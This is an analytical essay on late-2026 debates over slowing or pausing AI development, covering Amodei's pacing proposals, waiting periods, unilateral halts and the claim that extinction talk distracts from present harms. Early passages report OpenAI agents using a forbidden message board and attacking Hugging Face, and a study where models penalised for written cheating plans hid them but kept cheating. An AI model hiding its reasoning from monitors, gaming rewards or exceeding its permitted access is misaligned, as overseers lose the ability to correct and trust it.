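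But the events of July 2026 are hard to reconcile with her optimism. Tech Times UK reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a message board they weren't supposed to use and exchanged some 70,000 messages in a week, and that around 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with similar goals could do catastrophic damage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, no longer thinks that alignment is keeping up. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

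Belrose's most technical premise was that AI models are "white boxes", meaning that developers can read and rewrite every connection in them, which nobody can do with a human brain. During training, a method called gradient descent works out how to change each connection so that the model scores better. Belrose argued that this process is almost impossible to trick. If a model were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would almost surely make it less likely to do so, because the plotting wouldn't help its score.

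The flaw is that gradient descent removes only what lowers the score. If a model cheats undetected, its score goes up and training makes it cheat more. Researchers at OpenAI demonstrated a related problem in March 2025. They used a second model to monitor the written reasoning of a model in training, which often included explicit plans to cheat on its programming tasks. When they penalised the model for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out but kept cheating. Developers can see every number inside a model, as Belrose said, but they don't yet understand what most of the numbers mean.

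This is far from a secret plan to kill everyone, which nobody has found in a model. But it means people can't rely on ordinary training to remove such a plan if a model ever developed one.

Finally, Belrose expected AI to improve gradually unless a pause interfered, reasoning that each further increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, progress has been steady but much faster since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, at 14 points a year compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because models help to build their successors. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows down. Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 only about a 20% chance.

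If progress is going to be sudden anyway, a pause wouldn't be the cause. Belrose said that leaps are dangerous because people don't have time to correct mistakes. Applied to an intelligence explosion, her reasoning supports slowing down, provided the restart is gradual.

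## The calls of late 2026 to slow down or to stop alone

None of the leading AI companies wanted to slow down when Nora Belrose wrote her essay in 2023, but in September 2026 the heads of several said the industry should. AI models had begun to speed up AI research, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said the people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026).

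Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) describes the reaction. Within hours, Sam Altman agreed and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the call more cautiously. The Chinese government dismissed it. President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

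### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to align and protect each model, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

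His plan has three steps, which people could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

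Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The second may break antitrust law if competitors agree to hold back their products, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. The third raises the usual problem of verifying that the other side complies. Amodei would keep America's chip export controls in the meantime.

In late November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why he wouldn't go further. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

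The point about authoritarian states is a good reason for America not to stop alone for long, but not a reason to refuse a halt that China joins, and Amodei himself wants to negotiate with China. The benefits are a reason to keep a halt short, since a temporary halt only delays them. So his case against any halt depends mostly on his belief that careful companies can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei also doesn't say what evidence would persuade Anthropic to stop, which makes it hard to hold the company to its promise to do so.

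Amodei also thinks Anthropic can do more good by competing, an approach he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that its lead speeds up everyone else.

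There is some evidence for this influence. Within hours of Amodei's first essay, Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. But admitting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model, and Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's own practices are still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, matching them won't make anybody safe.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

The companies can't agree on limits to progress without some way to measure it. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, whereas Amodei's proposals are mostly about speed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter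 than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on a series of limits and put safeguards in place before each step up.

Jakub Pachocki had already suggested that companies adopt the same limits on pretraining loss (the error in predicting text), which he published for OpenAI's models. Each company would promise not to go below the next limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

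Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve, which laboratories rarely do, and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, and because companies could game it.

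Companies normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a high one, at least on paper. A company could game the limit by stopping pretraining just short of it and teaching the model the rest by reinforcement learning, where the limit doesn't apply. That might even make things worse, because models can learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's researchers found in 2025.

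A better yardstick would not settle who decides whether a company's safeguards are good enough for the next step. Amodei's second essay has the same problem. He wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but expects the decisions to be contested, because nobody has a reliable way to assess the risk. He would rather cap the computing power that companies can spend on AI research, which an inspector can check by counting chips, without judging whether a model is safe.

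### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period for new models. He points out that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and to speed up calculations on their chips, and few people worry about this. At the other extreme, models would do all the work of improving AI without human intervention or understanding. Models can't do this yet, but Amodei thinks they may be able to soon, and that letting them would be dangerous.

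He would therefore make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. People could use the time to examine a model before it helped build its successor. The law he outlines would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators.

As an experiment, Anthropic will start by waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait more than four times as long.

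A wait of 14 days delays progress by less than 14 days, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would make research 25% faster, the company spends 14 days on work that would have taken about 11, so it loses about three days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses seven. With a 90-day wait, the losses are 18 and 45 days. The wait therefore delays progress most when AI is doing most of the research, which is also when people have most reason to want a delay.

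Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has a much more detailed model of AI progress. It gives these median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are very uncertain, and some of the assumptions are generous. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027, before Congress could plausibly pass it, and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might seldom have to wait. The 14-day estimate also assumes that Anthropic keeps to the rule throughout the takeoff, when AI rapidly builds better AI and the company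 would be most tempted to drop an experiment.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal the model. Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to the estimate by Lifland's group.

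Amodei is thinking about Anthropic's position in the race, while Lifland is asking when dangerous AI will arrive. A company that releases its next model six weeks late could well lose customers, but the delay hardly affects when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic's researchers can keep experimenting while they wait. For the same reason, the delay probably reduces Anthropic's technical lead by less than Amodei implies.

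Even if every death during a delay is counted against these measures, a small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify them. If AI would end all deaths, a two-month delay would lead to about 10 million deaths, and it would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.125 percentage points. For a two-week delay, the figure is 0.03 points. A delay that let people catch one badly misaligned model before it designed its successor could easily reduce the risk by that much.

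The more serious complaint is that they don't provide enough time. Lifland, who wants many years of slower progress, considers the 14 days useful practice but recommends a longer waiting period.

Olle Häggström, the Swedish mathematician who criticised Bostrom for ignoring consent, is much harsher. After Amodei's first essay, he compared Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrects the proposed speed to 85 and says the driver needs to stop the car.

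Häggström supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of models before it can no longer stop them, and that no progress happens during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then give humanity 84 extra days. He means this estimate to be generous, and it is, because if research continued during the waits and each generation doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 42 days. He is also annoyed that Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt one unless his competitors must do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, unconditionally.

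The metaphor leaves out the other cars. OpenAI and several Chinese companies are driving toward the same canyon. If any of them goes over the edge, it takes everybody with it, so Häggström's driver might save nobody by stopping.

### Whether a careful company should stop alone

Scott Alexander uses "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that a company worried about alignment must stop whether or not its rivals do, and that its worried employees should quit, even those who work on alignment. Under this view, a worried country should also ban or heavily restrict AI even if China keeps racing. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

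Alexander would like a global pause but doubts it will happen, so he wants a fallback, which he calls Plan C. The careful companies would extend their lead and pause together just before AI became dangerous. They would then use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before the others caught up. A careful company that stops now gives up the lead it would need for this plan.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees with Alexander. His *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), which carries an advertisement for the AI company Mechanize, argues that safety takes money and time, and that only a company with a lead can spare much of either. If the leaders paused, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. But Decker also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years. If so, the leaders could pause for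 a few months now and still have time to rebuild their lead before AI could become that dangerous.

A company that stops alone can't achieve much unless others follow. Amodei estimates that the best American models are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of the Chinese ones and only a few months ahead of one another. If Anthropic stopped for good, OpenAI would presumably reach the same point a few months later. Anthropic has said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

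How likely other companies must be to follow depends on how much safer the careful company is. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives an example in which things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and 60% of the time if somebody else does, so the risk of catastrophe is 20% or 40%. Suppose also that the risk falls to 5% if everyone stops, and rises from 20% to 22% if a company stops briefly and then resumes, because it has lost a little of its lead.

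| What the careful company does | Risk if rivals also stop | Risk if rivals carry on | How likely rivals must be to follow for stopping to beat racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | Rivals don't stop | 20% | |
| Stops for good | 5% | 40% | 57% |
| Stops, but resumes if nobody follows | 5% | 22% | 12% |

With these numbers, stopping for good is a bad idea for the company unless its rivals are more likely than not to follow. If the chance is even, the risk is 22.5%, slightly higher than if it races. A temporary halt is a much better choice, because the company can go back to Plan C if the halt fails.

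The results change a lot if the careful company isn't much safer than the others. If the risk is 35% with Anthropic in front and 40% with someone else, stopping for good makes sense even with only a 15% chance that the others will follow. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and the risk is 90% whoever builds it, any chance that they will follow is enough. But another commenter guesses that Amodei puts the risk below 1% if his own company gets there first. Someone who believed that would never stop, since even a successful global halt leaves a 5% risk in this example. Much of the argument about stopping alone is therefore about how far to trust the careful companies.

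Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. Irving wants a temporary halt that ends if rivals don't join. The company can define the halt to suit itself, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and can adapt the terms as others join.

The company would also have to choose what to stop. Irving allows for halting only frontier training runs or all capabilities research, including small experiments. Lifland's estimate for the six-week delay suggests that halting only the training runs would do very little in the short run. Halting all capabilities research would slow the company far more but also use up more of its lead. If the company lost half its advantage, and the risk when it resumed was therefore 30%, rivals would have to be 40% likely to follow.

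Irving concedes that a conditional halt may be harder to get from a company than an unconditional one, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following. A rival might announce a pause while it was between training runs, or promise to pause once it had caught up. A company could reduce the ambiguity by naming a date and the evidence it expected by then, such as confirmation from embedded evaluators that a rival had stopped its training runs.

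Alexander could also say that a company can lobby for a global halt while it keeps racing. If lobbying had a 10% chance of success, the risk from racing would be 18.5% instead of 20%, and the conditional halt would need a 21% chance that rivals follow. It is hard to know whether such a halt would do better than lobbying, because nobody has tried one. Rivals might take a company much more seriously after it had given something up, or they might win its customers, as usually happens when a company stops improving its product.

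Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's point that a global pause probably won't happen, and calls it Alexander's strongest. But he doubts that working for a pause interferes much with the fallback. Better verification, better-informed politicians and companies that take alignment seriously would help in either case. He thinks a moderate version of SURA would probably help even if the race continued, though he isn't sure. He also thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

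Alexander's main argument has less force for individual employees than for a company, because the company keeps nearly all its lead when one researcher leaves. It matters more if many of the people who care about safety leave together. Mowshowitz says that quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works", and Coxon did resign shortly before Amodei called for a slowdown. But the two reasons Amodei gives for changing his mind are faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face.

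Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In his view, it amounts to the cruder belief that America should race because Americans are the good guys. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) cites Alexander's own earlier recommendation of "asymmetric weapons", methods such as honest debate that work better for people who are right. Buterin thinks that racing to build a powerful AI before your opponents do is the opposite of such methods, and that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

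He has a point, because any company can decide it is the careful one. Musk signed the 2023 letter and founded an AI company in the same month. If every founder who distrusts the others follows Plan C, the result is a race. But a rule that would work well if everyone adopted it can work badly for the first person to try it, and Buterin's principle leaves open how much risk that person should accept.

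Alexander's answer appears in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). He says he wants a mutual pause or, failing that, a pause among the careful companies, though he accepts that they might not manage it. But he rejects unilateral surrender. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army, and he wants nuclear disarmament but wouldn't ask one country to disarm while its enemies kept their bombs.

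Ben Pace replies with his own analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, after stopping the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

Ukraine is a poor analogy for a company whose own product might kill everyone, because a Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger the whole world. Pace's analogy is better in that respect, but it includes a government that can arrest both groups. A government with that much power over AI companies could impose a halt on all of them, which Alexander would welcome. Pace's last example comes closer to the hard case, in which nobody can impose a halt. He imagines an employee at a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding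 than the competitor's, and asks whether the employee should stay. There, it again matters how much safer the company's device really is.

### What the calls had produced by December

The most visible result was that the companies brought in outsiders. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. According to Amodei, the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* advocated similar steps across the industry. The American and Chinese governments also agreed on a hotline for AI incidents.

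The one notable delay to a release was at OpenAI. Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after it did badly in alignment tests. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

| What had happened by early December 2026 | What it slowed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outside evaluators | Nothing directly |
| The White House accord advocated similar steps | Nothing that anyone has reported |
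| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | One release |
| Anthropic postponed a pretraining run | That run by at least six weeks, and dangerous capabilities by perhaps two or three days |
| Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using new frontier models in capabilities research | Nothing yet, but perhaps two weeks if it keeps the promise |
| The companies' leaders proposed laws and shared limits | Nothing yet |

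The objection that talk of halting AI leads to no action is therefore no longer quite true. In 2023 no major laboratory changed its training plans because of the pause letter. In 2026 a leading company postponed a training run and cited safety as the reason. The cause is also easier to trace this time, because the man who called for the slowdown runs the company that slowed down. The shelved OpenAI model is weaker evidence, since a company might well hold back a model that failed its tests even if nobody had called for a slowdown or a halt.

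Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether postponing the run changed Anthropic's plans at all, since the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Others doubted this. One noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is hard to fake. Another expected an employee to expose a sham.

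Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though other news may have contributed. Critics have long suspected that executives' warnings serve their companies, and the rise won't change their minds. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already remarked that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which later raised $81 billion.

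David Karpf objects mainly to the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't, while nobody can punish Anthropic for ignoring METR. Amodei's second essay partly answers this. He now wants a law that would require evaluators and let the government block dangerous training, but Congress hasn't passed one.

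METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirmed that Anthropic's models were improving much faster than before. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That worry is reasonable for anyone who wants to slow the race, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

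Anthropic has also begun to publish some figures itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Evaluators would need such figures to check that a company was keeping to a waiting period, because it could otherwise secretly use a new model in its research. In January, evaluators may also be able to see whether Anthropic's security has improved enough to justify starting the postponed run. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it hasn't, but only Anthropic decides whether to do so.

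## The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of the AI industry think the argument about extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI already does, such as wrongful arrests, fraud and deepfake pornography. They don't much care whether Anthropic waits 14 days or 90 before using a new model in its research.

Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms make several different claims, any of which could be true without the others. Some mean that it makes the public worry less about present harms. Others mean that it draws money and researchers away from work on those harms, leads lawmakers to write the wrong laws, or helps AI companies.

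### From the extinction statement to September 2026

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They liked some of the letter's ideas, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring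 active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a single sentence asking the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This gave the critics a more prominent statement to object to. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023). Meta's leaders did not. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, but the widely quoted sentence leaves them out.

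*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published the next day, argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. In June, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, in a passage that Price (2024) quotes in *Big bang, low bar*.

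In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed neglected harms including discrimination in housing, health care and criminal justice, and software that helps employers underpay their workers. They also compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that can't reason, and called the idea of machines going rogue a fantasy. The comparison has become harder to defend, since Anthropic's models were doing about a quarter of the company's AI research by August 2026. But software can discriminate against tenants whether or not it can reason.

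The claim came back in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the executives called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) made a similar complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, though he thinks Coxon was sincere. A person can also want AI companies to slow down and still find talk of extinction unhelpful. Gary Marcus (2026) had signed the pause letter, but he argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse.

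### The complaint that safety talk holds back opportunity

Politicians and investors make a different complaint that is easy to confuse with this one. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". The investor Marc Andreessen had gone further in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names for a campaign against technology.

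Gebru, who works in tech ethics, wants more rules for AI products now and thinks that talk of extinction gets in the way. Vance and Andreessen want fewer rules and regard talk of either extinction or present harms as an obstacle. All three suspect that big companies may ask for safety regulation out of self-interest. Vance told the summit that when a big established company asks for such regulation, people should ask whom it would benefit.

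Some in this camp doubt the danger altogether. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the warnings as the latest in a series of panics and cites a 1964 prediction of famine. That is a strange example, because hard work by plant breeders and governments helped prevent the famine.

### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues turn the distraction claim into a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, on investment, executives' influence, companies' messages and law-making. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. Together the premises entail that talk of existential risk distracts from that harm, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

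Swoboda and colleagues mostly reject the first. They accept that investment rose, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They point out that executives in other industries have also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down the danger, as tobacco companies did. They also find little evidence that AI companies talk only about the future. In 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline.

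They also doubt the second premise, because more attention to one danger can bring more attention to another. But they accept there could be some trade-offs. For example, a researcher worried about bias might spend a year cleaning training data, which might do nothing to stop a superintelligence.

This is a fair assessment of the argument as they state it, but a critic doesn't need all four effects. If talk of extinction led politicians to write the wrong laws, it would be a distraction even if it didn't affect investment. The paper's evidence is also rather thin, and one of its authors works for the institute that published the pause letter. Attention, money and laws are therefore worth examining separately.

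### Public attention

Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, tested the effect on public attention directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which involved 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, all on one theme: AI as a threat to humanity, the harm it does now, or its benefits. To keep the headlines consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. Across the three experiments, they asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large the impact would be.

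If talk of extinction crowds out other worries, people who read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than people who read nothing. The table shows the differences in their average ratings:

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
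| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The earlier figures for capability come from the first experiment, and those for likelihood and impact from the second. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for making many comparisons, only three of the eight results were statistically significant: both figures in the top row and the +0.18. In the third experiment, they also measured capability on a ten-point scale and found rises of 0.31 for existential harm and 0.14 for present harms, but neither was significant after the correction.

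The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction claim. It just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051 after the correction, against 0.05), so dismissing it would be wrong. But when Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question in the third experiment, they found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Judging by its p-value, that result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. The gap between the two experiments is rather large to be due to chance alone. Unlike the third, the second experiment included Britons and asked each person to rate only one present harm, and either difference might have affected the results.

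Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means human extinction, and suggests that some participants weren't taking the question literally.

A few alarming headlines don't seem to make people care less about deepfakes, but this is little evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, and even less about legislatures or budgets. Someone who rates two dangers on separate scales can rate both highly, whereas a committee with time for only one has to choose between them. Legislators also listen to lobbyists and party leaders, who weren't in the sample.

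Swoboda and colleagues cite some evidence from outside the laboratory. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady as talk of extinction spread in 2023. ChatGPT made people curious about AI in general, so these searches might have grown more without the talk of extinction, but they didn't collapse. Lennard herself provides some evidence against the claim. She finds it suspicious that the executives issued their warnings just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. But opposition to both had grown through more than three years of talk about extinction.

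### Money and talent

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the McGill University neuroscientist Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, makes the most careful case that talk of extinction takes resources from work on present harms. It argues that governments can pass only so many laws a year, that academics can think about only so many problems, and that money goes to whatever people call a priority. People also copy one another's concerns, so attention tends to gather on the same problems. If extinction became a global priority, the paper says, there would be less left for work on privacy, jobs and biased software.

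All of this is plausible, but it doesn't show where the money would come from. A foundation that gives more to research on extinction might give less to research on bias, or less to an unrelated cause such as opera.

Grants for work on present harms went up, at least those that are easy to check. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Gebru's institute got $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, and in 2025 a group of foundations committed $500 million over five years to making AI serve people. These are only a few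 large donors, and they might have given even more if nobody had mentioned extinction, but the groups that complained most about distraction were not running out of money because of talk of extinction.

The loss of company staff who worked on present harms is more worrying. Gebru says Google fired her in December 2020 in a dispute over "Stochastic Parrots". Twitter cut its AI ethics team in November 2022, Microsoft laid off one of its own a few months later, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Talk of extinction is unlikely to have caused these losses, since the first three came before the extinction statement and Meta's leaders hadn't signed it.

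Britain offers better evidence for the claim. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not focus on freedom of speech or bias, which is one of the harms the critics cite. The institute did set up a team to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child abuse images, so it didn't drop present harms altogether.

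### Laws

American legislators have passed few laws about catastrophic AI risk and many about other AI issues, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction steered law-making. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, and only California and New York passed laws that year aimed mainly at catastrophic risk. Congress has passed nothing to prevent extinction, but it has made publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent a crime. The House passed that bill by 409 votes to 2.

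Biden's executive order of October 2023 is a good test of this claim because his officials wrote it when talk of extinction was at its height. The order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models, as Swoboda and colleagues note. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had said that the focus on hypothetical dangers diverts legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". The following year, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, arguing partly that it overlooked the dangers of smaller models.

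At the international summit Britain hosted in November 2023, however, three of the four sessions on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that domestic law and existing international talks were better places to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits don't spend much time on local air pollution either. But governments still have to deal with present harms somewhere, and a minister who has just hosted an AI summit may feel that they have already done enough about AI.

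None of this shows what legislators would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. They might have passed 150 measures instead of 100. But when these laws met opposition in America, the reason was usually the complaint Vance had made in Paris. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by AI, one of the most ambitious attempts to address the harms on Hanna and Bender's list.

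### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Gebru's main charge is about power. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so as to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, a podcast transcribed by Duran (2026), she says the executives' underlying message is that AI will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if they don't.

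That is a little unkind, but it is close to the plan Scott Alexander defends, in which the careful companies stay ahead and make one system safe before the careless ones catch up. There is also some evidence of self-regulation. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that two days before Gebru's interview, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives joined President Trump to sign voluntary safety standards. Hanna and Bender had complained about similar "toothless" promises to President Biden in 2023. But Trump dislikes regulation, so he would have been very unlikely to write strict liability laws even if the executives had kept quiet about extinction.

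Gebru's explanation of the timing is weaker. She told Duran that the companies were emphasising the danger more because they wanted to sell shares and win defence contracts, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to sell shares. Her theory is hard to test because it explains both selling and not selling. Anthropic later listed its shares.

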